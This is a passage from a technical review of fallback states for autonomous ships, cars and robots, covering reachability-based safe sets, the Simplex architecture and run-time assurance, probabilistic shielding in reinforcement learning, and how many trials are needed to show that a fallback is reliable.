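Paragraph 9.6.2 uses the term "fallback state" differently, recommending that systems recover from failures and "continue operating at a reduced performance level (fallback state)". Under paragraph 8.3.3, a ship that keeps operating within its envelope after a system has left its design domain is only in a degraded state. A ship that slows from 12 to 8 knots because one radar has failed would be in a fallback state under paragraph 9.6.2 but in a degraded state under paragraph 8.3.3.

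The difference matters because, if the slower ship is in a fallback state, it should alert its operators to this, its record should list the state, and a risk assessment should show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The Code defines a fallback state only for the ship, and the form for the record explicitly excludes individual systems, so it is hard to reconcile the paragraphs by assuming that 9.6.2 is about individual systems and 8.3.3 about the whole ship. It seems best to treat 9.6.2 as loose drafting and follow 8.3.3, which also agrees better with the classification by Stolte and colleagues, where reduced performance in a safe state is fail-degraded.

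Paragraph 8.7.2 is harder to reconcile with the rest because it expects the responsible crew and remote operators to be ready at all times to step in for any autonomous function without endangering the task. An operator ashore can't do that when the link is down, which the chapters on connectivity and security assume will sometimes happen. The sensible reading is that 8.7.2 is a staffing rule calling for enough qualified people to be on duty and paying attention, and that the fallback state covers the times when they can't reach the ship.

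Under this reading, the risk assessment should count only what the ship can do by itself as protection against any trigger that could also cut off the operator. A designer who takes "at all times" literally might mistakenly count the operator as a protective layer against every hazard, including a lost link.

### A cargo ship in a harbour approach

Suppose an operator ashore is steering a 90 m cargo ship towards a harbour at 8 knots (4.1 m/s), along a channel 150 m wide, when the link fails. The ship has a simple automatic navigation system and can hold its position with thrusters, drop an anchor, or turn round and head for open water. The figures in this example are invented but realistic.

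Wind limits the first option. The ship's side has an area of about 900 m², and a 10 m/s wind exerts about 56 kilonewtons (kN) on it. The thrusters can produce 100 kN sideways. Because the wind force grows with the square of the wind speed, the thrusters reach their limit at about 13 m/s, even without a current.

Whether the ship can anchor depends on the depth of the water and the room around it. A common rule of thumb is that the chain should be about five times as long as the water is deep. In 15 m of water that is 75 m of chain, and the ship can swing around its anchor in a circle with a radius of about 165 m. If it anchors in the channel, it may block the whole width and run aground at the edge.

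A ship that has to cover 3 nautical miles at 6 knots takes half an hour to reach open water. If 12 ships an hour are coming in at the same speed, it would meet about 12 on the way and have to avoid each one without help.

| Conditions | Hold position | Anchor | Head for open water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 8 m/s, depth 15 m, little traffic | Works, using about a third of the thrusters' force | Works if the ship has room to swing | Works, but adds half an hour of unsupervised sailing |
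| The same with a wind of 18 m/s | Fails, since it would take about 180 kN | Works only if the anchor grips well | Probably best, if the ship still has room to turn |
| Light wind, depth 60 m | Works | Fails, since the ship needs 300 m of chain and carries 220 m | Works |
| Light wind, depth 15 m, heavy traffic | Works beside the channel but obstructs it from inside | The same, but the ship takes longer to clear the way | Risky, because of the number of ships it meets |

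No option is best in every row, so the ship needs more than one fallback state and a rule for choosing between them. The harbour in this example has waiting areas beside the channel, 1 km apart. This is how the specification for holding position might look:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid message from the operations centre for 10 seconds |
| Entry condition | Average wind below 10 m/s; thrusters and positioning working; a free waiting area within reach |
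| Action | Slow down, steer into the waiting area and hold position there |
| Properties to hold | Stay within 30 m of the chosen point; show the agreed signals; keep enough power in reserve to anchor |
| Maximum duration | 20 minutes |
| People to notify | The master and remote operator by a second channel, harbour traffic control, and nearby ships by automatic radio message |
| Exit condition | The link has been steady for 2 minutes, and the operator has checked the surroundings and accepted control |
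| Next fallback | Anchor in the waiting area if the ship drifts more than 30 m, the wind exceeds the limit or the 20 minutes run out |
| Test that would show failure | Cut the link without warning at various points of the approach, in winds close to the limit. The ship fails if it leaves the 30 m circle, enters the channel again or does not alert traffic control within 30 seconds |

The wind limit of 10 m/s is well below the 13 m/s that the thrusters can withstand at most, which leaves some thrust for gusts and currents. The 20-minute limit keeps the ship from relying on its thrusters indefinitely. It also lets the operators know when the ship will be at anchor at the latest, so they can decide whether to send a boat.

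Filling in the row for the next fallback, anchoring, shows that the waiting areas must be larger than holding position requires. To hold its position, the ship needs little more than its own length and the 30 m of permitted drift. If it has to anchor after drifting 30 m, it may drift at 0.5 m/s for another three minutes before the anchor grips, and then swing through a radius of 165 m. It therefore needs about 285 m of clear water around its starting point.

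In a stronger wind, the entry condition is not met, and the ship should not try to hold its position. Anchoring then has to work as the first response, or the ship has to head for open water while it still has room to turn. The ship should not be in the channel under remote control unless it can do one of these.

### Keeping the fallback state within reach

Before the link to its operators fails, an autonomous ship has to determine whether it can reach a fallback state safely. In general, a system may continue normal operation only while a harmless path to a fallback state would remain after every next step that its designers consider possible.

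The ship therefore has a series of decision points. If it slows at 0.02 m/s², it needs about 420 m and nearly three and a half minutes to stop, and it covers another 41 m during the ten seconds of silence that trigger the fallback. Once it is closer than about 465 m to waiting area A, it can no longer stop there and depends on area B, 1 km further on, so it has to check that area B is free before it passes that point. If it checks only on reaching A and finds another ship in B, it can't stop in either area.

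Engineers can compute the set of acceptable states by working backwards from the fallback. Let *F* be the states in which the system can safely stay. Then

*S*₀ = *F*

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ together with every harmless state from which some action leads into *S*ₖ, whatever else happens

Here "whatever else happens" covers every event in a set *W* that the designers consider possible, such as a gust or a car braking. *S*₁ contains the states that are at most one step from the fallback, *S*₂ those at most two steps away, and so on. The system may take a normal action only if every state the action could lead to lies in one of these sets. Otherwise it must start its fallback now, while it still has a path to the fallback state.

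A car in fog shows how the rule sets a speed limit. Suppose that the car can see 60 m, decides what to do every half second and brakes at 4 m/s². It may carry on for another half second at speed *v* only if it could then still stop within the distance it can see now:

0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ 60

The highest speed that satisfies this is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At 80 km/h, the car would need about 73 m, so it has to slow down even though nothing is in its way.

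The permitted speed also depends heavily on *W*. The calculation assumes that anything hidden in the fog is standing still. If the designers allow for an oncoming car in the same lane at the same speed, both cars need room to stop, so the permitted speed is much lower.

### Inevitable collisions and invariably safe sets

Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if every possible course of action from it eventually ends in a collision. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 22 m away is in such a state if it can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and has no room to swerve, because it needs 25 m to stop. A program that checks only the next second would not detect the danger, because at 20 m/s the car takes slightly more than a second to reach the wall.

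Working out which states make a collision unavoidable takes a lot of computation, especially in traffic, where the answer depends on what other road users do. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff instead identify safe states, defining a state as safe if the car can get from it to another safe state without a collision. Because this definition is recursive, it needs a starting point, and they use a car standing still at a permitted distance behind another stopped car. They then work backwards in time to find an invariably safe set, a region of positions and speeds from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely.

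Computing the whole set is usually too slow for a moving car, so they compute a smaller set that lies inside it. It contains the states in which the car keeps enough distance to brake behind the vehicle ahead, and those in which it can still swerve into the next lane and be safe there. The distance needed for braking is

*v*²/2*a* − *v*ₗ²/2*a*ₗ + *vδ*

where *v* and *a* are the car's speed and braking rate, *v*ₗ and *a*ₗ are those of the vehicle ahead, and *δ* is the car's reaction time. Calculating the smaller set for one urban scene took less than 0.3 milliseconds. In that scene, its boundary was never more than 3.1 m from that of a larger set that is certain to contain every safe state, so the car loses little by using the quick method.

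The same scene shows why a collision-free plan is not enough. A car is preparing to overtake, and the planner offers two manoeuvres, each 3.5 seconds long and free of collisions. One ends at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s, a difference of about 3 km/h. Only the slower one ends in the safe set, because after the faster one the car could not stop in time if the next vehicle braked.

In another example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a two-lane motorway when a vehicle doing 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead. By the formula, with both braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car would need a gap of almost 20 m to avoid a collision by braking alone. It is still in the safe set because it can swerve into the left lane, but it must start to do so within 0.15 seconds. When Pek and Althoff block the left lane with an obstacle, the car is safe only if it is allowed to use the hard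 shoulder, so whether a fallback is within reach can depend on a traffic rule.

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about other road users:

- The car knows how hard they can brake and accelerate.
- They keep a safe distance from other vehicles.
- They stop accelerating at a set maximum speed.
- They do not reverse in their lane.
- They change lanes only into a lane with the same direction of travel.
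- They do not accelerate while somebody is overtaking them.

Designers can drop any of these assumptions, but the safe set then shrinks, sometimes to nothing. If two cars 50 m apart approach each other, each at 20 m/s, either could swerve into the other's path and hit it in 1.25 seconds. A car that allowed for this could hardly ever use an ordinary country road. Designers therefore need some assumptions, and the best they can do is write them down and check how often people break them.

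If another driver breaks a traffic rule, for example by running into the back of a queue, Pek and Althoff argue that the automated car would not be accountable. That is a reasonable answer about blame, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, since the people in the car are hurt either way. Their starting point, a car stopped in a traffic lane, is also one of the positions in which a following driver is most likely to hit it.

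A more serious limitation of these fallbacks is that they assume correct software and enough spare hardware that faults can be ignored. The method keeps a fault-free car out of situations it could not escape, but it does not show that the escape would still work after the computer planning it had failed.

### Storing an escape path in advance

Safe Halt, the emergency system from Stolte and colleagues' example, addresses that limitation by preparing the path while the main software still works. Ackermann (2023) developed it in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* for the prototype vehicles of UNICARagil, a German research project. After a failure, Safe Halt reconstructs the stored path and adjusts the speed along it, using its own processing of long-range and short-range sensor data.

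This division of labour puts the difficult decision, where to stop, before the failure, and leaves only a simpler one for afterwards. A car could combine it with the reachability rule by accepting a new normal plan only if it comes with a new emergency path that starts where the plan's next step ends. If the planner can't find such a path, the car follows the last emergency path it stored. With a new path every tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 m between updates.

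The stored path can still go out of date in the seconds after the failure. If a van pulls up across it, a system that adjusts only the speed can stop in front of the van but not steer around it, so the car may end up in a traffic lane. This weakness is tolerable if the path is short, but traffic has a lot of time to change if the path runs for a kilometre to the next lay-by. Ackermann lists validation and an evaluation of which stopping condition carries the lowest risk in a given situation among future work, so the choice of stopping place remains an open problem.

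The free corridor is a simpler version of the idea for cars without such a system. A remotely driven car must always have enough empty road ahead to brake to a stop. If the link fails, the car stops within that stretch without needing a view of the road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* credits the free corridor to three papers, whose first authors are Diermeyer, Tang and Hoffmann.

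If the car takes half a second to notice the loss and brakes at 4 m/s², the corridor has to be about 31 m long at 50 km/h and 13 m at 30 km/h. This is easy to keep clear on an empty road, but in city traffic another driver may well pull into the gap. If one does so 14 m ahead and the rule ignores that car's own movement, the remote driver has to slow to about 32 km/h to restore the corridor. Harder braking would shorten the corridor, but the simulations by Brettin and colleagues show how it can affect the driver behind.

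The free corridor also accounts only for what is already there when the link fails. If a pedestrian steps into it afterwards, a car that brakes without sensing its surroundings will not brake any harder. The corridor does nothing about traffic from behind. It makes braking to a standstill harmless only for those in front of the car, and only if nobody enters the corridor, which is much less than the general rule requires.

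### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

The most demanding of these proposals starts from a common plan for remote operators. When an automated car reaches a construction site that its design doesn't cover, it calls an operator, who drives it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and nobody knows whether the automation can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre in a place it wasn't designed for.

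Brettin, Salem, Hans and Maurer describe the resulting dilemma in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. An automated car needs a remote driver mostly outside the design domain of its automation, but it has a backup only inside that domain. People often claim that remote operation extends an automated car's domain without accounting for this missing backup.

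One proposal is to define a separate domain for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. A dedicated onboard system would carry out that manoeuvre. It could work in more conditions than the ordinary automation because it would only have to bring the car to an acceptable stop, not complete a journey.

One example is a car on a highway with a limit of 80 km/h. The automation drives in dry weather. In rain, an operator takes over, and the car has a system that can stop it safely. Neither arrangement works in snow. The authorities might therefore allow the service in summer but not in winter, when snow is likely.

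Other approaches measure the mobile network and keep the car away from places with poor reception. Good measurements make failures rarer, but the car's manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts and can't guarantee the connection. Under the proposal, safety depends on equipment in the car, because the link will sometimes fail. The manufacturer could then treat the link as an ordinary quality matter, without having to prove that it meets a safety rating.

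The IMO Code, by contrast, treats radio coverage as part of a ship's operational envelope, so a ship that loses a link it depends on leaves its envelope and has to enter a fallback state. The proposed domain for cars excludes every place where a car couldn't survive a lost link, so a car that loses its link remains within its permitted conditions. The approach for cars seems better because it requires designers to check the fallback before the trip. A ship could meet the same standard if its envelope included only waters where one of its fallback states was always available.

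The idea has some official support. According to the same paper, under BSI's guide on remotely operated vehicles, these vehicles are already expected to have enough self-driving ability on board to perform a safe manoeuvre when the link degrades, although the guide describes the problem as still under research. The German regulation on remote driving of July 2025 also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify how the vehicle should perform it. The proposal conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system, not of a dedicated system.

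The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that a system able to stop the car acceptably in every permitted condition, with no driver to fall back on, is in effect a level 4 system, and remote driving was meant to make such a system unnecessary. But this doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because a remotely driven car without such a system relies on its connection to stop acceptably in some of those conditions.

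### What the rule costs in availability

All these methods make a system safer partly by keeping it out of situations it would usually have handled safely. Suppose a city has dry weather on 60% of days, rain on 30% and snow on 10%. Automation that works only in dry weather runs on 60% of days. With an operator and a stopping system for rain, the service runs on 90%. If the company also let operators drive in snow, the service would run every day, so the rule against driving in snow stops it on about 36 days a year.

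Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the link fails. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours on each of those 36 days, would drive 28,800 hours in total. This example assumes that one in 20 lost links would cause a serious collision in snow.

| Link fails once in | Failures on snow days each year | Serious collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | About 58 | About 3 a year |
| 5,000 hours | About 6 | About 1 in 3½ years |
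| 50,000 hours | About 0.6 | About 1 in 35 years |

These invented numbers show why a company might sincerely think the rule too strict. With a very reliable link, it gives up a tenth of its service to prevent a collision that might never happen. But nobody can establish the last row in advance. The fleet would have to drive half a million hours in snow to observe even ten failures at that rate, and a single change in the phone network could make the data worthless.

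It is often better to change the operation so that an easier fallback is good enough. A remotely driven car could pass through the construction site at walking pace, where it can stop within a metre or so and a following driver has plenty of time to react. Such a blind stop would not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre in the 2026 paper, but at that speed it might well meet a threshold for acceptable risk if somebody can soon reach the car and move it.

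Better equipment can also make the fallback state available more often. If the cargo ship can reliably hold its position only in winds up to 10 m/s, and the wind at the harbour exceeds that for a fifth of the year, the ship can't rely on this fallback for a total of about 73 days. Raising the limit to 14 m/s takes about twice the thruster force. If the wind exceeds 14 m/s only 5% of the time, the stronger thrusters make the fallback available for about 55 of those 73 days. The owner can compare the price of the thrusters with the cost of waiting outside the harbour, or of putting a crew on board for the approach in bad weather.

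The easiest way to increase availability is to remove an event from *W*, the set of events considered possible. If the cargo ship's designers decide that two waiting areas will never be full at once, the ship can enter the channel more often without new equipment. The reachability check would also pass more often, but the actual danger would not change. Whoever approves the system should therefore review changes to *W* as critically as changes to the brakes or thrusters, and should have records from real operation to compare *W* with.

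## What non-deterministic behaviour changes

To compile *W*, designers have to know what could happen next, but for many autonomous systems nobody fully knows even what the machine itself could do. A system is non-deterministic if it can behave differently on repeated runs from what appears to be the same starting situation. For example, a delivery robot may pass a parked bicycle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, although it set off from the same spot with the same instructions. The source of this difference affects what a test of the system's fallback can show.

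### Four sources of varying behaviour

| Source | Example | Can engineers repeat a run exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the environment | A gust pushes a drone sideways | Only in a simulation that replays the same gust |
| Random sampling in the program | A planner tries randomly chosen paths and keeps the best one | Yes, by reusing the same random numbers, but this tests only one of many possible runs |
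| Timing and numerical effects | A camera image arrives just after a decision instead of just before it | Only if they control when each calculation happens and in what order |
| Learning after deployment | A robot adapts its steering to a worn wheel | Yes, by restoring the old version, which is no longer the one in use |

Numerical effects arise because computers round numbers, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, which may finish in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change a decision that was already close.

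Delays can vary a great deal. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network balancing a pendulum. In 10,000 samples, a full round of sensing, calculation and communication took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, within a control cycle that allowed 4 milliseconds. Even if the network calculates the same command each time, the pendulum will already have moved when a late command arrives.

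A learned model can be deterministic and still hard to predict. An image classifier that is no longer being updated gives the same answer to the same image every time, apart from rounding effects. But changing a few pixels may change its answer from "pedestrian" to "shadow", and it is hard to tell in advance which pixels would do so. Burton and McDermid (2023) warn in *Closing the gaps* that such uncertainties can build up through a system until its behaviour is "seemingly non-deterministic".

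Running one image through the fixed classifier 1,000 times shows no more than running it once, so the engineer needs 1,000 different images. A planner that samples at random might pass 999 runs from the same start and fail the next, so repeating the run can reveal new failures. On a real vehicle the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a camera rarely records exactly the same image twice.

### Where it weakens a fallback

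Designers can no longer list every failure in advance. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are situations that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun shining into a camera. They also argue that dangerous unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a number for "sufficiently unlikely", and that some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in a complex system. It therefore helps to trigger the fallback by effects as well as causes, because a monitor can detect that a robot has strayed from its path even if nobody foresaw the reason.

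A failure may also disappear when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Suppose a robot fails to stop in 1 out of 200 runs from the same starting conditions. An engineer changes the software, repeats the run ten times and sees no failure. This is almost no evidence that the change worked, because the old software would also have completed ten runs without a failure 95% of the time. It takes about 600 clean runs to bring that probability down to 5%.

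The monitor itself can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 minutes, and the monitor catches 99% of these but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless minutes. In a million minutes, it misses one danger and triggers about 1,000 needless fallbacks, or about ten for every justified one. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases misses.

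*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that uses nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply its path bends. With 30 waypoints on either side, the robot can underestimate a sharp bend and miss a danger, but with only five, sensor noise can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. The team chose 30 for the real robot, which still had a brief false alarm when its navigation software replanned the path.

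Finally, the fallback may rely on the perception that has just failed, as in the Cruise collision. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk on a small rover by having the monitor and fallback use a laser scanner instead of the camera. But the neural network also used the scanner's distances, so a faulty scanner could give both controllers wrong distances.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler verified one, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the controllers. One control cycle works like this:

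1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as the pendulum's angles and speeds.
2. The unverified controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to understand how it works.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce.
4. If the verified controller could still recover the system from the predicted state, the command goes through. Otherwise the verified controller takes over immediately.
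5. The unverified controller gets control back only when the system is well inside the set of recoverable states, so that the two do not alternate rapidly.

The argument for safety resembles the reachability rule. If the system starts in a recoverable state and every accepted command keeps it in one, the verified controller can always bring it back. This holds whatever the unverified controller does, even if it is random, badly trained or still learning.

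Control engineers call the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its target the region of attraction. It is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so they use a smaller region that they believe lies inside it. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used the states *x* that satisfy

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

Here *x* contains the two angles and two speeds, and *P* is a fixed table of weights. The left side is an index of instability, from 0 when the pendulum is balanced to 1 at the edge of the region. The verified controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. The calculation takes less than half a microsecond.

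Nesti and colleagues left out step 3 and checked only the current state, because computing time was limited and the region was conservative. This caused no problems in their experiments, but they warn that one bad command could take a system straight past the recoverable states.

As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at about 3 m/s, and it reacted within a tenth of a second to a cardboard box thrown into its path. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. A human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again, so the rover could be stuck if nobody does.

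### A test on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested how well the argument holds on a real robot. The robot, designed for pavements, has to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated the recoverable states in advance for 24 settings of a simple steering controller, which took about 100 minutes per setting, and chose two settings as fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, while the other, designed for 1.5 m/s, usually recovers faster.

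They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used for the calculation. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, and the monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m.

They then used a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, followed by the real robot. These are the results on circular paths, with the counts added up over all curves and controller settings:

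| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation in the realistic simulation | Largest deviation of the real robot | Real interventions that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

The mathematical proof holds for a robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond at once, but the real robot's wheels slipped and its motors lagged. Looking more steps ahead compensated for this by making the system switch away from the main controller earlier, which leaves that controller less freedom. However, the researchers had to find by trial how many steps were enough, so the proof no longer supplies the guarantee. They suggest including slip and motor delays in future calculations.

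Finally, the system guarded a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track with a 12-step lookahead, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m and needed three brief interventions, not counting those at the start and end of the track. This is encouraging, but three interventions are too few to reliably reveal a fallback that fails one time in twenty.

### The premises behind the guarantee

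The Simplex argument depends on three assumptions, and non-determinism can still undermine each of them, even though it no longer matters in the main controller.

The monitor must be able to detect the relevant state. The rover's monitor receives three distances, ahead and to either side, so a staircase leading down would probably register as free space. In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a review that discusses 40 papers from several industries, Müller, Jung and colleagues found that many safety methods assume the information they need is available. Some assume that hazards are detected reliably, and one assumes that the position and speed of every road user are known precisely.

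The system also has to switch in time. The robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide, but 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest of 81,749 cycles, almost 150 times as long. That was still well within the 50-millisecond cycle, but the measurements don't prove that a decision could never take longer. As a safeguard, the pendulum's monitor checks whether the neural network has delivered a fresh command and can switch if it hasn't.

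Lastly, the simple controller must be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. Nesti and colleagues tested this by varying the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and sampling the edge of the region from which the controller is expected to recover. They found no unrecoverable state inside that region, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The states a car can recover from depend on what other people do. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use the term "closed world assumption" for the idea that engineers can determine these states at design time. They relax this assumption by giving the supervising system its own view of the traffic, which makes the system more capable but harder to verify.

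### Run-time assurance in aviation

The aviation industry has turned this architecture into a standard, which ASTM lists as active. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers uncrewed aircraft that contain functions developed without the usual aerospace safety process, such as machine learning or non-deterministic algorithms.

| Simplex | F3269 | Role |
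|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Complex function | Does the normal work |
| Verified controller | Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who is in control |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on the selected output |
| (No equivalent) | Input manager | Checks data for consistency before the other parts use it |

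The standard separates the limit the aircraft must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 m and can climb at 5 m/s. If the recovery function takes one second to react and then slows the climb at 2.5 m/s², the drone rises another 10 m. The monitor therefore has to act at 110 m or lower. Crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, which gives testers a clear criterion.

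It also defines coverage as the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor is reliable in winds up to 15 m/s but the recovery function only up to 12 m/s, the system has coverage only up to 12 m/s. Between 12 and 15 m/s, the monitor is of no use except perhaps to warn somebody.

ASTM defines a safe state as one in which the larger system "is within acceptable limits". An instrument can check these limits, such as height or speed, but somebody still has to show that staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. The standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, but a fallback that must work when nobody answers can't rely on one.

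A developer can change the complex function after certification with less need to repeat the approval, because the safety case doesn't rely on that function. This suits systems that learn after deployment, as long as the monitor and recovery function don't learn too.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. Zheng and colleagues would also require a model's interface to report "unknown" when the model can't interpret a scene, rather than present a guess as fact. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the design.

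### Shielding a learned controller

A shield is more selective than a Simplex switch because it blocks individual actions and leaves the controller in charge. Researchers mostly use shields in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state. When outcomes are uncertain, almost any action has a tiny probability of doing so, so the shield may leave the controller no actions to choose from.

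Probabilistic shields therefore tolerate some risk. In one common form, described in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield allows action *a* in state *s* if

the best achievable probability of staying safe for *h* steps after *a* ≥ 1 − *θ*

where *θ* is the accepted risk. The trouble is that the shield ignores the risk a system has already taken. Suppose *θ* is 1%, and at every step a shortcut is available that carries a 1% chance of a crash but is otherwise harmless. The shield allows the shortcut every time. A controller that takes it 100 times crashes with a probability of 63%.

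*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) makes this criticism of standard probabilistic shields in general. One remedy is to have the shield account for the system's history. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a current "safety level" to each state and proves that a controller is safe if it uses only this enlarged state and stays within the shield. With a total allowance of 1%, the controller in the example could take the shortcut only once.

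These proofs need correct probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from recorded data and guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the shield allows only sufficiently safe actions. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a learned component estimates risk, and the paper's theory focuses on deterministic environments. A shield can also lead the system into a state where it allows no action, so the system still needs a fallback.

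### A probabilistic definition of an acceptable state

When outcomes vary, it makes little sense to ask whether harm will follow from a state. A more useful definition is that a state *s* is acceptable if

Pr(harm within time *T*, starting from *s* under the fallback controller) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the highest probability of harm that people accept. This is the threshold meaning of "safe" with a duration added. It covers the manoeuvre as well as the place where it ends.

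If conditions can change, the definition works only if the probability accounts for the changes. Suppose a shuttle stopped at the roadside has a collision risk of 0.0001 per hour in daylight and 0.0005 per hour in the dark, *T* is two hours and *ε* is 0.0005. At noon the risk over *T* is 0.0002, so the state is acceptable. An hour before nightfall it is 0.0006, so the state is unacceptable, even though the road looks the same as it did at noon. If nobody can forecast the conditions, the cautious choice is to assume the worst conditions that are reasonably likely.

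A single value of *ε* handles rare severe harm badly because it ignores severity. Under a limit of 1 in 2,000, a state with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a bruise would fail, but a state with a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing a bus full of people would pass. Each class of harm therefore needs its own limit, as in the risk norm proposed by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues. The limits for the worst harms will be so low that no realistic number of tests can confirm that a state meets them.

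The choice of *T* alone can decide the result. A drone hovering with 12 minutes of battery left may be acceptable for a *T* of 10 minutes, but not for 15. A shuttle with a constant risk of 0.0001 per hour exceeds a total risk of 1% after about 100 hours, so even a very good stopping place fails if *T* is long enough. It seems best to set *T* to the longest time that help could plausibly take, and to require that the system be in another acceptable state when *T* ends. Only repeating the test every ten minutes would let the risk add up, as with the shields.

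### How many tests a fallback needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a fallback fails less than once in 10,000 activations. If it failed exactly that often, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure would be

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, a fallback that fails once in 10,000 trials must have at most a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials, so 0.9999^*n* must be at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 trials. A fallback that fails more often than this limit would also pass at most 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate limit.

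| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Running 30,000 trials takes about seven months at one trial every ten minutes, day and night. By the same arithmetic, the 70 successful interventions by the robot that looked 15 steps ahead rule out only failure rates above about 4%, even if the interventions were all independent.

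Trials are often not independent. If a team runs 300 sessions of 100 trials each, all trials in a session share the same weather, track and vehicle. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of trials per session and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth only about 2,750, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 900. In the extreme case, 30,000 runs of a deterministic simulation with the same inputs are worth one trial.

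Simulated trials are also weaker evidence because the simulation may be wrong. Taken at face value, the 4,000 idealised runs by Jäger and colleagues would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,300. But the real robot, using the same one-step prediction, broke its limit in more than half of its interventions. The test conditions weren't identical, but even allowing for that, the simulated figure isn't a useful estimate of the real robot's failure rate.

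A simple inequality shows how far simulation can help:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which reality fails where the simulation passes

To estimate the last term, the developer must run matching real tests. If 300 of these tests reveal no missed failure, the term could still be as high as 1 in 100, and millions of simulated runs can't lower that upper limit. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures and choosing hard cases for real tests than for proving that failures are rare.

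The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the fallback will take over. A fallback tested on 30,000 dry days may never have run on the ice that makes the main controller fail. If the fallback learns or is updated after the trials, the developer has results only for the old version.

### Must the fallback be deterministic?

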